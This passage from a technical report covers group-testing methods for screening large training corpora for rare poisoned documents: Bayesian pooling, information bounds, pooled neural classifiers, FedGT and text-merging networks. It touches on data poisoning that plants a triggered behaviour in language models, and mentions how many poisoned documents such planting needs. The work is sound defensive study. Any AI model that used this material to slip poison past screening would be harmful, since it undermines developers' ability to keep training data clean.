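Individual checks can all run at once, and Dorfman's scheme takes two rounds. In Hwang's method, each check depends on the previous result, so the 28 checks in the example take 28 rounds. Repeating checks need not add rounds, because all the checks on one pool can run together, but the tester then can't skip checks by stopping early. Noisy binary search adds rounds because each answer affects the choice of the next pool.

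The tester can shorten the wait by dividing the 1,000 documents into three pools of about 333 and searching them in parallel. If each pool contains one positive, a search takes up to 11 rounds: one check on the whole pool, up to nine to find the positive, and one on the remaining documents. The three searches use at most 33 checks in total, compared with 29 for Hwang's method in the worst case.

In theory, far fewer rounds are enough. Scarlett showed that if checks never err and the tester accepts a small risk of failure, two rounds can match the leading term in the number of checks Hwang's method uses. When checks can err, the first round of Scarlett's two-round scheme produces a list of suspects. The second round checks each suspect several times and searches the other documents for any that the first round missed. The way of interpreting the first round that needs the fewest checks takes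 an impractical amount of computation, and a practical substitute needs about 44% more checks in that round. A later four-round scheme relies on error-correcting codes, which Teo and Scarlett argue would be too short to work well even with ten billion items.

Rounds are less of a problem for training data than for medical tests, because a developer can search many batches at the same time. A billion documents make a million batches of 1,000. If each batch contains at most three positives and every answer is right, Hwang's method finishes them all within 29 rounds, with up to a million checks per round to keep the hardware busy. If each round took an hour, the whole search would take at most 29 hours.

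## Bayesian updating and choosing the next pool

In Hwang's method, a negative result removes a pool from the search, and most of the repairs try to make that result reliable enough to act on. Noisy binary search instead adjusts the weight on each position, but it looks for one positive at a time. Bayesian group testing extends this approach to any number of positives and to pools that overlap. The tester keeps a probability for every possible set of positive documents, revises these probabilities after each check, and uses them to choose the next pool.

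### The effect of one result

This example uses a pool of 10 documents, a prevalence of 2%, and a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. Cuturi and colleagues used these error rates in their simulations, and Cuturi and Vert (2020) describe them in *Exploring Faster Screening with Fewer Tests via Bayesian Group Testing* as representative of the machines then used for Covid-19 tests.

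The probability that the pool contains at least one positive document is f = 1 − (1 − p)^g, which is 0.183 here. The check can come out positive because it detects such a document or because it errs on a clean pool, so the probability of a positive result is

$$q = \mathrm{Se}\, f + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-f)$$

or 0.180. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after a result. It multiplies the hypothesis's earlier probability by the probability of that result if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the overall probability of the result. If one particular document is positive, its pool contains a positive, and the check detects this with probability Se. Therefore

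$$P(\text{document positive} \mid \text{positive result}) = \frac{p\,\mathrm{Se}}{q}, \qquad P(\text{document positive} \mid \text{negative result}) = \frac{p\,(1-\mathrm{Se})}{1-q}$$

After a positive result, each document in the pool has a probability of 0.017/0.180, or about 9.4%, of being positive. After a negative result, that probability is 0.003/0.820, or about 0.37%. One check therefore moves every document's probability up or down by a factor of about five, but it leaves a 14% chance that a positive pool is clean and a 3.3% chance that a negative pool contains a positive.

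Checking the same pool again can't raise each document's probability of being positive much above its current 9.4%. Even if the tester knew for certain that the pool contained a positive, that probability would be only p/f, or 10.9%. To find out which document is responsible, the tester has to check part of the pool. Checking one of the ten documents individually would raise its probability to 75% if the result is positive and lower it to 1.6% if the result is negative.

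### Why documents in a positive pool depend on each other

Before the check, the documents' statuses are independent. A positive result makes them dependent, because one positive document is enough to explain the result. If the tester learns that the first document in the positive pool is itself positive, the probability that each of the other nine is positive falls from 9.4% to its original 2%. If the first document is clean, that probability rises slightly, to 10.2%.

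In *Bayesian group testing with dilution effects*, Tatsuoka, Chen and Lu (2022) give an example with two people, A and B, whose risks before testing are 5% and 10%. After their pooled sample tests positive, the probability that only B is positive is 62%, that only A is positive 29%, that both are 3%, and that neither is 6%. A's overall probability of being positive is then 33%, and B's is 65%. Multiplying these, as if the two results were independent, would give a 21% chance that both are positive, more than six times the correct probability.

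The tester therefore needs the probabilities of whole combinations. After a positive result, the tester multiplies the probability of every combination that puts at least one positive document in the pool by Se, multiplies the probability of every other combination by 1 − Sp, and rescales so that the total is 1. After a negative result, the multipliers are 1 − Se and Sp, respectively. To get the probability that a single document is positive, the tester adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which it is positive.

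Bayesian updating avoids one mistake in Hwang's method. Suppose the pool of 10 tests positive and the tester then establishes that nine of the documents are clean. Hwang's method would classify the tenth as positive by elimination. But its posterior probability of being positive is only 37%, because with only one document left unchecked, a false positive on the pool is the more likely explanation.

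The starting probabilities needn't be equal, as the case of A and B shows. A developer might set them from the website a document came from, or from the score of a cheap filter. Aldridge and colleagues explain that the counting bound then becomes the sum of the documents' separate uncertainties, which is smaller than it would be if every document had the average risk. If half the documents have a 0.1% chance of being positive and the other half have a 3.9% chance, the average is still 2%, but the minimum number of checks falls by 12%.

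### When to remove, keep or check again

If leaving a positive document in the corpus is L times as bad as removing a clean one, and no more checks are possible, the developer should remove a document when its posterior probability of being positive exceeds 1/(1 + L). Cuturi and colleagues classified people as infected above a probability of 3% when the prevalence was 2%, and above 10% when it was 5%. Under the same rule, these thresholds correspond to a missed case being about 32 times and 9 times as bad as a false alarm, respectively.

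Such a low threshold may suit training data, where losing a clean document usually does little harm. In the example, a developer with a threshold of 3% could remove every positive pool of 10 without further checks. That would remove 85% of the positive documents with a tenth of the checks of individual screening, but it would also discard 18% of the corpus, compared with 4.6% for individual screening.

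When more checks are possible, the developer needs a threshold above which it removes a document and a lower one below which it keeps it. Documents between the two go into further pools. Adding up the posterior probabilities of a group of documents gives the expected number of positives among them, which helps in setting the lower threshold. In a corpus of a million documents, the first round of pools of 10 would leave about 820,000 documents with a posterior probability of 0.37%, and about 3,000 of those would be positive. If that is too many, the developer has to check some negative pools again.

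Poisoned documents are so rare that a document must test positive several times before it is likely to be poisoned. At a prevalence of one in four million, a document that tests positive four times in a row has only a 14% chance of being poisoned. A fifth positive result raises this to 82%. A developer willing to lose 10,000 clean documents to remove one poisoned document could remove a document after two positive results. These figures assume that errors are independent across tests, because the update treats each result as new evidence.

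### How much a check is expected to tell

We can also use the posterior to choose which pool to check next. The binary entropy h, written H(ρ) in the bounds for noisy search, measures in bits the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. A pool's mutual information is the average number of bits by which checking it should reduce the uncertainty about the documents.

Directly computing the mutual information between a pool's result and the documents' true statuses would require the posterior for each possible result. Because mutual information is symmetric, it can be computed more easily as the uncertainty of the result minus the uncertainty about the result that would remain if the tester already knew every document's true status.

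The result is positive with probability q, so its uncertainty is h(q). If the tester knew that the pool contained a positive, the only remaining uncertainty would be whether the classifier detects it, which is h(Se). If the tester knew that the pool was clean, it would be h(Sp). The first case has probability f and the second 1 − f, which gives the formula that Cuturi and colleagues derive for a single pool:

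$$I = h\big(\mathrm{Se}\, f + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-f)\big) - f\,h(\mathrm{Se}) - (1-f)\,h(\mathrm{Sp})$$

The table applies this to unchecked documents at a prevalence of 2%, with the same classifier and with a perfect one.

| Pool size | Chance of containing a positive | Bits per check, Se 0.85 and Sp 0.97 | Bits per check, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.26 | 0.46 |
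| 10 | 18% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 31 | 47% | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.27 | 0.56 |

Checking a pool of 10 documents yields six times as much information as checking one document. The most informative pool size is about 31, but any size from 20 to 50 gives more than 90% of the maximum information.

### Even odds and halving

When checks never err, h(Se) and h(Sp) are both zero and the formula reduces to h(f), which is largest when f is one half. These are the same even odds that the counting bound requires. At a prevalence of 2%, that means a pool of about 34 documents. Hwang's method approximates this rule in the size of its first pools and in its halving.

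Classifier errors shift the most informative odds slightly away from even. In the example, false negatives are more common than false positives, so the result is less predictable for a pool that contains a positive than for a clean one. The most informative pool therefore has a 47% chance of containing a positive. The difference hardly matters in practice, because a pool with exactly even odds yields over 99% as much information.

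The formula depends on the members of a pool only through f, so it works equally well after some results are in. Suppose the pool of 10 has tested positive. Any five of its documents have a 45% chance of including a positive, and any six have a 54% chance. Five is the better choice, which means halving the pool. Adding one unchecked document from outside the pool to the five would raise the chance to 46%, which is very slightly closer to the best value. Hwang's method never mixes documents in this way.

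The two methods differ more in what happens next. If the first five documents test negative, Hwang's method discards them and searches the other five. The Bayesian version instead gives a 68% chance that the other five include a positive, an 11% chance that the first five do, and a 22% chance that the whole pool is clean and the original positive result was wrong. These add up to slightly more than 100% because both halves could contain a positive. The tester would probably check three or four of the other five next, but could return to the first five later without a special backtracking procedure.

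For very rare positives, the rule starts with the largest pools allowed, as Dorfman's scheme does. It becomes more useful once a pool tests positive. At a prevalence of one in four million, a pool of 100 that tests positive once still has a 99.9% chance of being clean, so it is too early to halve it. Testing the same 100 documents again is the most informative next step until the pool has tested positive four times in a row. The chance that it contains a poisoned document is then 94%.

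### The fewest checks with an error-prone classifier

Symmetric errors multiply the counting bound by 1/(1 − H(ρ)). When false positives and false negatives have different rates, the maximum of the formula above takes the place of 1 − H(ρ). Information theorists call this maximum the capacity, C. For a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97, it is 0.59 bits. The minimum number of checks becomes

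$$T \geq \frac{1}{C} \log_2 \binom{n}{k}$$

up to a small allowance for failure. Aldridge and colleagues state that this limit applies whether or not the tester adapts the pools to earlier results.

At a prevalence of 2%, the bound rises from 0.14 to 0.24 checks per document. With the more accurate classifier used earlier (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.99), C is 0.72, and at a prevalence of 1% the bound rises from 0.081 to 0.11. Most of the possible saving therefore remains with errors of this size.

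Classifier errors also make individual screening less informative. At 2% prevalence, checking each document once provides only 0.07 of the 0.14 bits needed per document, so about half of the uncertainty remains. In principle, an average of 0.24 well-chosen pooled checks per document could give a more accurate result.

*Noisy Group Testing via Spatial Coupling* (Coja-Oghlan, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2024) proves that a tester can get close to the bound even with every pool fixed in advance. For any combination of sensitivity and specificity, if the number of positives k grows more slowly than the number of items n, about (k/C) log₂ (n/k) tests are enough to classify all but a vanishing share of the positives correctly. No adaptive method can achieve this with fewer tests. So if a few mistakes are acceptable and the collection is large enough, adapting the pools takes extra rounds and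 saves almost no tests.

That last result needs some care, because it concerns the limit of very large collections. The design places items in a sequence of compartments, so that items already classified help classify those in the next compartments. Aldridge and colleagues know of no experiments that have tried the error-free version.

Identifying every item correctly is harder. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues found that an error rate of 1% can noticeably increase the number of tests needed, and that pools with even odds of testing positive are no longer always best. *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2024) covers the case of equal error rates and leaves open whether another way of fixing the pools in advance would need fewer tests.

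Hintze, Krieg and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Linear Group Testing Exact Thresholds and Efficient Algorithms*, settled the question for a prevalence that stays constant as the collection grows, which is closer to the situation with harmful topics. For adaptive testing, the number of tests needed to classify every item correctly approaches

$$\frac{p\, n \ln n}{D}, \qquad D = \mathrm{Se} \ln \frac{\mathrm{Se}}{1-\mathrm{Sp}} + (1-\mathrm{Se}) \ln \frac{1-\mathrm{Se}}{\mathrm{Sp}}$$

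D measures how easily repeated checks can tell a positive document from a clean one, and it is 2.56 in the example. An adaptive tester can spend most of the checks on the few documents that are probably positive, which is why the formula contains p. With pools fixed in advance, every document needs enough checks to make a mistake unlikely. In the example, the formula for fixed pools gives about 13 times as many checks, or roughly 1.5 per document for a million documents. A developer who wants no mistakes therefore benefits greatly from adaptive testing.

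At realistic sizes, however, the adaptive formula understates the number of checks needed. For a billion documents it gives 0.16 checks per document, below the capacity bound's minimum of 0.24. The formula omits terms that grow only in proportion to n, and those terms dominate until n exceeds ten trillion. Hintze and colleagues also point out that false positives add more checks to adaptive testing than false negatives do. Swapping the two error rates in the example would increase the formula's result by 50%.

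### Computing the posterior and the pool

With n documents, there are 2^n combinations of positive and clean. Cuturi and colleagues put the practical limit for storing a probability for every combination at about 25 items, which means 33 million numbers. Tatsuoka and colleagues reached the same size with distributed computing.

For larger sets, Cuturi and colleagues approximate the posterior with a sample of 10,000 particles, each a complete guess about who is infected. When new results arrive, the algorithm gives more weight to particles that fit them well, then copies particles with high weight and drops those with low weight. It introduces the results gradually so that a few particles don't immediately get most of the weight. Copying creates many duplicates, so the algorithm then goes through each particle person by person, proposing to switch each one between infected and healthy. It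 accepts a switch with a probability that depends on how well the new combination fits the evidence. A person's estimated probability of infection is the share of particles in which that person is infected.

There are as many possible pools as there are combinations of documents, so the algorithm builds a pool greedily. It adds three documents one at a time, each time choosing the one that increases the mutual information most, then removes the two whose removal helps most. It repeats these steps until the mutual information stops improving or the pool is full.

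A laboratory usually runs several tests at once, and the pools that score best individually might overlap and provide the same information. The algorithm therefore scores each new pool together with those it has already chosen for that run. Cuturi and colleagues also tried a second score, which measures how well the posterior is expected to rank infected people above healthy ones.

### The simulations

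Cuturi and colleagues simulated 70 people at prevalences of 2% and 5%, with the error rates used above and at most 10 people per pool. The laboratory ran eight tests at a time for five rounds, or 40 tests in all. They repeated each simulation 5,000 times and compared their two methods with these alternatives:

- Dorfman's scheme
- Dorfman's first round, followed by Hwang's halving of the positive pools
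- random pools, sized to give roughly even odds of a positive result
- a published set of 22 fixed pools designed for 70 people, followed by random pools
- random or fixed pools, followed by a version of Dorfman's scheme that puts people with similar posterior probabilities together

Both Bayesian methods beat all the alternatives by a wide margin. According to Cuturi and Vert, at a prevalence of 2% they were ahead after as few as 24 tests and were significantly more accurate than 70 individual tests. This is plausible because pooling can yield more information per test. At this prevalence, 70 individual tests yield 4.8 bits, about half of the 9.9 bits of uncertainty about 70 people. Seven separate pools of 10 yield 2.9 bits, 60% as much information from a tenth of the tests.

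Every method in the comparison used the same Bayesian calculation to interpret its results, so the differences come from the choice of pools. But the version of Hwang's halving had none of the repairs for errors described earlier, such as repeated checks or the confirmation steps of Teo and Scarlett. The simulations therefore don't show how much better the Bayesian choice is than a splitting method designed for errors.

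The Bayesian methods also performed well when their assumptions were somewhat wrong. Cuturi and colleagues set the true prevalence at 5% and the true sensitivity at 85%, but supplied the methods with prevalence values of 3% or 8% and sensitivity values of 78% or 92%. Both methods still clearly outperformed the alternatives. The mutual-information method also did much better than the alternatives in a test with 96 people where sensitivity fell as pools grew.

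Larger errors in these inputs would be harder to notice. In the running example, 18% of pools test positive, but a prevalence of 3% and a sensitivity of 0.6 would produce the same share. A developer who used only pools of 10 and saw only the share that tested positive couldn't distinguish this case from the running example. The developer could measure sensitivity separately by adding known positives to pools of clean documents.

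### A faster method that sometimes fails

Loopy belief propagation is the usual shortcut for computing the probability that each item is positive. It passes numbers back and forth between items and tests. The number sent from an item to a test is how likely the item is to be positive according to all its other tests. The number sent back measures how well the test's result fits with that item being positive, given the numbers received from the test's other members. After enough rounds, the numbers usually settle. Aldridge and colleagues report strong experimental results, but note that work on the method has offered no guarantees of its performance.

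Cuturi and colleagues found that belief propagation often didn't converge. After 1,000 rounds, a substantial share of simulations still had at least one person whose probability of infection changed by more than 0.5 from one round to the next, alternating between probably infected and probably healthy. They think contradictory test results cause this, especially in small pools. Random pools were also significantly less accurate with belief propagation than with particles.

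Belief propagation is faster by orders of magnitude, though, so their program runs it first and switches to particles only if any probability is still changing by more than 2% after 1,000 rounds. This was about as accurate as using particles every time.

Others have also used belief propagation to choose the pools. *Active pooling design in group testing based on Bayesian posterior prediction* (2020) selects the pool whose result is most uncertain, which took fewer tests than using random pools. That criterion maximises only the first term of the mutual information, so it ignores the classifier's noise. At the error rates in the example, it would lead to pools of 42 rather than 31 and lose about 4% of the information. *Efficient and accurate group testing via Belief Propagation* (2021) adds tests in stages to reduce the uncertainty of the posterior while avoiding very large pools. It includes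 a case where sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95.

### From 70 people to a corpus

All these methods choose the next round's pools without considering later rounds, so they can miss a pool that yields slightly less information now but might make a much better one possible later. This seems not to matter much in the long run. Tatsuoka and colleagues studied a similar rule, which picks the pool whose chance of being clean is closest to one half. They proved that the probability of the true combination approaches 1 at the fastest possible exponential rate, even when sensitivity falls with pool size. This guarantee applies after many tests, and a developer whose budget allows only a fraction of a check per document may stop long before then.

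Choosing many pools at once takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to evaluate all 2^k possible sets of results to score k pools jointly. That is 256 sets for the eight tests in the simulations, but over a million for 20 tests. Cuturi and colleagues name this as a limit of their method.

The size of the set is the larger obstacle. *Leveraging Axis-Aligned Subspaces for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Group Testing* (2025) adapts the approach to find the few variables that matter in a large optimisation problem, and notes that a posterior over 2^n combinations quickly becomes impractical to store. Chen, Qi and colleagues, in *SBGT*, spread the exact calculation over many computers, but each extra item still doubles the number of combinations, so a thousand times as much computing power adds only about 10 items.

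A developer would therefore have to cut the corpus into small blocks and treat each separately. This loses little information if positives are scattered at random, because results from one block then give no information about another. But a billion documents make about 14 million blocks of 70, and Cuturi and Vert report that sampling took a few minutes on a graphics processor. If each block needed three minutes and saved 30 checks, the calculation would take six seconds of processor time for every check saved. A language model can probably read an ordinary document in less time than that. Hardware has improved since 2020, but the calculation would have to take much less processor time to be worthwhile.

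Two features of document screening should reduce the computation. First, if all blocks have the same size and the same starting probabilities, the same sequence of results always leads to the same next pool, so the developer could compute the next pool for each common sequence once and look it up for millions of blocks. Second, when positives are rare, nearly all of the 2^n combinations are too unlikely to matter. A block of 100 documents has only 5,051 combinations with at most two positives, and at a prevalence of 0.1%, the chance of three or more is about 0.015%. An exact calculation over those 5,051 combinations would be quick, and the developer could set aside any block whose results fit none of them well.

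## Merging several items inside a neural network

All the calculations so far assume that a classifier can check a pool as if it were a single item. Documents don't mix the way blood samples do in a tube, and placing them end to end doesn't reduce the amount of text to process. The alternative is to merge them inside the classifier, as Liang and Zou did with images.

### Three ways to merge images

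Liang and Zou started with ResNeXt-101, an image classifier that needs about 16.5 billion multiplications per image. Like other neural networks, it passes its input through a series of layers. The early layers pick out simple features such as edges, and the later ones combine these into objects. Each layer produces a grid of numbers, so a tester can merge several images at any layer by combining their grids. Liang and Zou compared three designs:

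- Average the pixels of all the images before they enter the network, like a multiple exposure in photography.
- Run the first layers on each image separately, merge the features, and run the remaining layers once on the result.
- Merge in a tree: combine the images in pairs after a few layers, run some more layers on each pair, combine the pairs into fours, and so on.

Averaging a pool of four images reduces each to a quarter of its normal contrast, so a firearm appears faintly, mixed with three other pictures. For the other two designs, Liang and Zou kept the largest value at each position instead. A strong response to a firearm is then kept in full unless another image in the pool produces a stronger one at the same position.

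Because the classifier had been trained only on single images, Liang and Zou retrained it for several passes on pools of merged images. Half of these pools contained at least one firearm, and each pool was labeled only by whether it contained one. A network trained on large pools also worked well on smaller ones, so the same network could be used in every round of a search that splits positive pools.

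### What merging saves

If layer i costs c_i to run on one image, and a network with m layers merges pools of g images after layer t, then the cost per image of a pooled check is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i + \frac{1}{g} \sum_{i=t+1}^{m} c_i$$

The early layers still run on every image, so pooling reduces only the computation in the later layers. If a is the early layers' share of the network's total computation and g is the pool size, the first round takes a + (1 − a)/g times as much computation as individual testing. Liang and Zou's results imply that a was about 22% when they merged features. Pools of 16 therefore reduced the first round's computation to 27% of that for individual testing, and no pool size could have reduced it below 22%.

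This limits the savings much more tightly than the factor of g that applied when a pooled check took as much compute as a single one. With pools of 100, the first round would take about 23% of the compute of individual screening rather than 1%, even if no document were positive. Merging earlier would reduce this minimum, but it gives the network less chance to pick out each item's important features before they mix. Tree merging is a compromise that combines a few images early and the rest later. With pools of 16, its first round took about 20% of the compute of individual testing.

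### The test on firearm images

Liang and Zou tested these designs on 48,800 images, of which 0.1% showed firearms. They chose this prevalence to match the reported share of violent images on Facebook. The table shows some of their results. The two-round schemes are Dorfman's, and the several-round schemes split positive pools into smaller pools before checking single images.

| Scheme | Pool size | Firearms found | Clean images flagged | Checks | Computation |
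|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual testing | 1 | 100% | 0.18% | 48,800 | 100% |
| Averaged pixels, two rounds | 2 | 92% | 0.08% | 27,394 | 56% |
| Averaged pixels, two rounds | 4 | 64% | 0.07% | 18,864 | 39% |
| Merged features, two rounds | 8 | 100% | 0.04% | 8,356 | 36% |
| Merged features, two rounds | 16 | 100% | 0.07% | 9,338 | 40% |
| Tree, two rounds | 8 | 100% | 0.05% | 9,308 | 32% |
| Tree, two rounds | 16 | 100% | 0.08% | 15,626 | 46% |
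| Merged features, several rounds | 16 | 100% | 0.02% | 5,130 | 31% |
| Tree, several rounds | 16 | 100% | 0.02% | 6,726 | 26% |

Averaging pixels caused such severe dilution that more than a third of the firearms went undetected in pools of only four. Merging features avoided this, and the best scheme found every firearm with 26% of the computation. It also reduced false positives, as pooling usually does, flagging only about 10 clean images compared with about 88 for individual testing.

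The number of checks is a poor guide to the amount of computation here. With pools of 16 and several rounds, the tree needed about 1,600 more checks than plain feature merging but less computation overall, because each of its pooled checks required less.

In the two-round tree scheme, pools of 16 needed many more checks than pools of eight. With perfect checks, they would have needed fewer. There were about 50 firearms, so at most 50 pools could contain one, and the totals would be at most about 3,850 checks for pools of 16 and 6,500 for pools of eight. But Liang and Zou's totals imply that 786 of the 3,050 pools of 16 tested positive, compared with 401 of the 6,100 pools of eight. Nearly all of these were false alarms. Specificity was therefore only about 0.75 for pools of 16, compared with 0.94 for pools of eight, and each false alarm in a pool of 16 led to twice as many further checks.

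Some increase in false alarms is unavoidable, because a larger pool has more images that could cause one. But if each image caused false alarms only as often as it did when tested alone, about 3% of clean pools of 16 would have tested positive, and about 25% did. Merging itself must therefore have caused most of the errors. Perhaps taking the largest value at each position sometimes combines parts of different images into something that looks like a firearm.

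This is a serious problem for a developer looking for rare poison, because with a specificity of 0.75, Dorfman's scheme can't reduce the number of tests by more than a factor of four, however rare the positives are. Splitting the positive pools helps a lot, as the last row of the table shows, because the smaller pools have far fewer false alarms.

The 100% figures are also uncertain because, at a prevalence of 0.1%, they are based on only about 49 firearm images. If the true sensitivity were 94%, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding all 49, so the result doesn't rule out that the method misses one positive in 17. Several schemes reached 100%, but this doesn't make the figures more certain because they all used the same images. The images were probably also easy, since the classifier found every one of them in individual testing.

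### Counting the positives in a pool

A larger study, *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, did find signs of dilution. Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade drew on 931 firearm images, most or all of them from films and television, and mixed them with ordinary images to make test sets of a million, with a prevalence of 0.1% to 10%. They used pools of eight and merged features as Liang and Zou did, but trained the network to estimate how many firearm images a pool contained.

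Ghosh and colleagues fixed all the pools in advance. They made 50 pools from each batch of 100 images, with every image in four pools and no two images together in more than one. The early layers ran once per image, and its four pools reused the result. These layers account for 22% of the computation in individual testing (a = 0.22), and there were half as many pools as images, so pooling should take 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5, or 61%, of the computation. The measured figure was also 61%. A decoding algorithm then looked for a small set of positives that fitted the 50 estimates.

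Counting the positives in a pool can clear images that a yes-or-no answer can't. If the count for a pool of eight is two and the other pools identify both positives, the remaining six images are clean. The benefit depends on prevalence. At 10%, a perfect count for a pool of eight yields 1.67 bits on average, compared with 0.99 for a perfect yes-or-no answer. At 1%, the figures are 0.41 and 0.39. For poison at one in four million, the difference is negligible because a pool will almost never contain two poisoned documents.

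The estimates were usually within one of the true number. An error of one matters little when a pool contains four positives, but when it contains only one, the estimate can be zero. Ghosh and colleagues found that such misses were more common at low prevalence, where most positive pools contain only one firearm. Their method had much higher sensitivity than Dorfman's scheme because each image was also in three other pools, so the decoding could correct one wrong result.

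The counting method was more sensitive than Dorfman's scheme but slower when positives were rare. Counting took about 3,000 seconds to test a million images at every prevalence. Dorfman's scheme took 2,081 seconds at a prevalence of 0.1% and 4,315 at 10%, and became slower than counting at about 4%. Testing the images one by one took 5,899 seconds.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried tree merging in early experiments, but it wasn't accurate on their images. Tree merging cut computation to 26% in the earlier study, but it may not work as well on harder material.

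They adapted the method for cases where nobody knows in advance what the unwanted images look like, as is usually true for a developer looking for poisoned documents. This version learns the normal features of clean pools and flags pools that fit them badly. In tests with kinds of off-topic images that were not in the training data, 11% of clean pools falsely tested positive, compared with 2% when the network had been trained to detect the unwanted images. Poisoned documents would probably be harder to detect, since they can be ordinary text apart from one phrase, while an off-topic image differs from the others almost everywhere.

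Later work by Grampurohit, Mulleti and Rajwade (2025), *Verifiable Deep Quantitative Group Testing*, used a small neural network to decode results from pools that report counts. The network identified the positives accurately even when some counts were wrong. That would make the decoding more robust, but it wouldn't change how well the classifier detects a single positive in a pool.

### Pooling model updates

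In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by sending updates to a server and keeping their data to themselves. Each update is a list of numbers, so the server can add several together as easily as a lab mixes blood samples. Many systems use a protocol that shows the server only the combined update, because individual updates can reveal private data. This also makes it hard to tell whether one participant is training on poisoned data.

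In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025) put 15 participants into eight overlapping groups of four. The server had access only to the combined model from each group. It tested these eight models on 100 labelled images, sorted the models into clusters, and treated the best-performing cluster as clean. It then calculated the posterior probability that each participant was malicious, assuming 5% of the test results were wrong, and removed the suspected participants from training.

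The tests were often less accurate than that. When malicious participants relabelled one class of images as another, the error rate was 5.4% for handwritten digits, 9.2% for small photographs and 19.5% for images of skin lesions. In the last case, the participants' data varied widely, and some of the errors came from honest participants whose unusual data made the model worse.

The method still worked fairly well. In one experiment with the small photographs, five of the 15 participants labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model mistook nearly 40% of horses for deer. One version of FedGT reduced this to 5.3%, with a slight loss of overall accuracy. Another version, which removes only as many participants as it estimates to be malicious, reduced it to 18.3%.

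FedGT pools updates to protect privacy. Pooling couldn't save much work when a third of the participants are malicious, because a random group of four is then entirely honest only 15% of the time. Xhemrishi and colleagues designed FedGT for fewer than about 50 participants, and the computation needed for exact decoding grows exponentially with the number of tests.

FedGT tests data by its effect on a model, so a similar test might catch poison that no classifier can detect in the text. A developer could train a small model on each pool of documents and see how it behaves. But the poison would be extremely diluted. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents weren't enough to plant the behaviour, so a pool containing one would probably produce a model that behaves normally. The developer would also need to know which phrase triggers the behaviour.

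### What a text version would need

Text is harder to merge than images. The images in these studies all had the same dimensions, and a given grid position meant the same thing in each one. Documents, however, can differ greatly in length, and the fiftieth word of one has no relation to the fiftieth word of another. A text classifier would therefore need to keep the documents distinguishable after merging, or turn each one into a fixed-size summary first.

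Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) took the first approach in *DataMUX*. Their network applies a fixed transformation to each input before combining them, then recovers a separate answer for each. They tested it on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With 20 inputs merged, throughput rose by a factor of 11 and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. With 40, throughput rose by a factor of 18 and accuracy fell by less than 4 points.

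Other results are less encouraging. Xu and colleagues ran the early layers on each text separately, much as Liang and Zou did with images, and left the language model unchanged. Merging just two texts lowered average accuracy over four tasks from 83.2% to 81.2% for BERT, a small language model, and from 91.9% to 82.6% for the largest version of T5, another language model. Larger models generally lost more accuracy, which is a bad sign for a developer who wants to pool documents because the classifier is large. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 86.4% with Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, but the merging components had been trained on the tasks and the unmerged model had not.

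Accuracy also fell as Xu and colleagues merged more texts. It stayed relatively high even with 16 texts when they were merged after six layers, but merging later reduces the speed-up. For pairs of texts, the speed-up dropped from about 2.1 times with no separate layers before merging to 1.5 times with six.

Similar methods also lose accuracy gradually. Merging two to four inputs in a language-model architecture lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points in *MIMONets* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2023). In *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025), accuracy on images fell from 97.0% with two merged inputs to 93.1% with eight.

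All four methods recover a label for every input. Detecting whether a pool contains any positive is easier, so a network trained only for that might do better. But average accuracy on tasks where every answer is common is a poor guide to how often a network would miss one rare positive among clean texts. The language tasks that Murahari and Xu used also involve only a sentence or a short passage, while a poisoned document might have one suspicious line in several pages.

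### Merging summaries of documents

The second approach is to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and pool the embeddings. *Group Testing for Accurate and Efficient Range-Based Near Neighbor Search* (Shah, Mittal and Rajwade, 2023) uses this approach to find images similar to a given one. It adds up the embeddings in a pool and measures the similarity between the sum and the target. If none of the numbers are negative, the sum's similarity is the total of the members' similarities, so a total below the threshold rules out every member and the search can't miss a match. If the total is above the threshold, the search splits the pool in half.

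Dilution is impossible in this scheme, but false alarms are common because small similarities add up. In one collection, the average similarity between unrelated images was about 0.02, so a pool of about 45 would typically reach the threshold of 0.8. In a collection of faces, the average was about 0.1, and a pool of eight was enough to reach it. The search needed about 12,000 comparisons for a million images in the first collection and 141,000 for half a million in the second. Shah and colleagues describe a variant that allows negative numbers, which most text embeddings contain, but they did not test it.

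Pooling the comparisons saves little work when screening a corpus, because the developer must first compute an embedding for every document, and comparing each embedding with a target then takes almost no computation. Pooling would make sense only if the embeddings already existed and the developer had a very large number of targets.

A more useful arrangement would have a small model produce the embeddings and a large one read many of them at once. The same formula applies, with the small model in place of the early layers. If the small model takes 2% as much computation per document as the large one, then a is about 2%, and the maximum reduction in computation rises from a factor of 4.5 to about 50. *Leveraging Passage Embeddings for Efficient Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar arrangement to rank search results: each passage becomes a single embedding,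 and a language model reads the whole list. Part of the training has the model reconstruct a passage from its embedding, which should help preserve details. However, ranking passages by relevance is very different from detecting one planted phrase.

A less drastic option is to shorten each document partway through the model. *Layer-wise Token Compression for Efficient Document Reranking* (2026) merges neighbouring tokens at a chosen layer, leaving as few as 20% of them. One of its settings puts 20 documents in the same prompt. If the merging happens a fifth of the way through the model and computation is proportional to the number of tokens, keeping 20% of the tokens takes about 36% of the original computation. Each document keeps its own tokens, so the documents don't interfere as they do when a network adds them together, but the saving no longer grows with the size of the pool.

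A design theorem that Liang and Zou cite gives some support to merging embeddings. It shows that any function of a set that ignores the order of its members can be computed by transforming each member separately, adding the results, and transforming the total. Whether a pool contains a positive document doesn't depend on the order of the documents, so suitable transformations exist. The theorem doesn't establish how much computation each member needs before the addition, and the saving depends on that amount.

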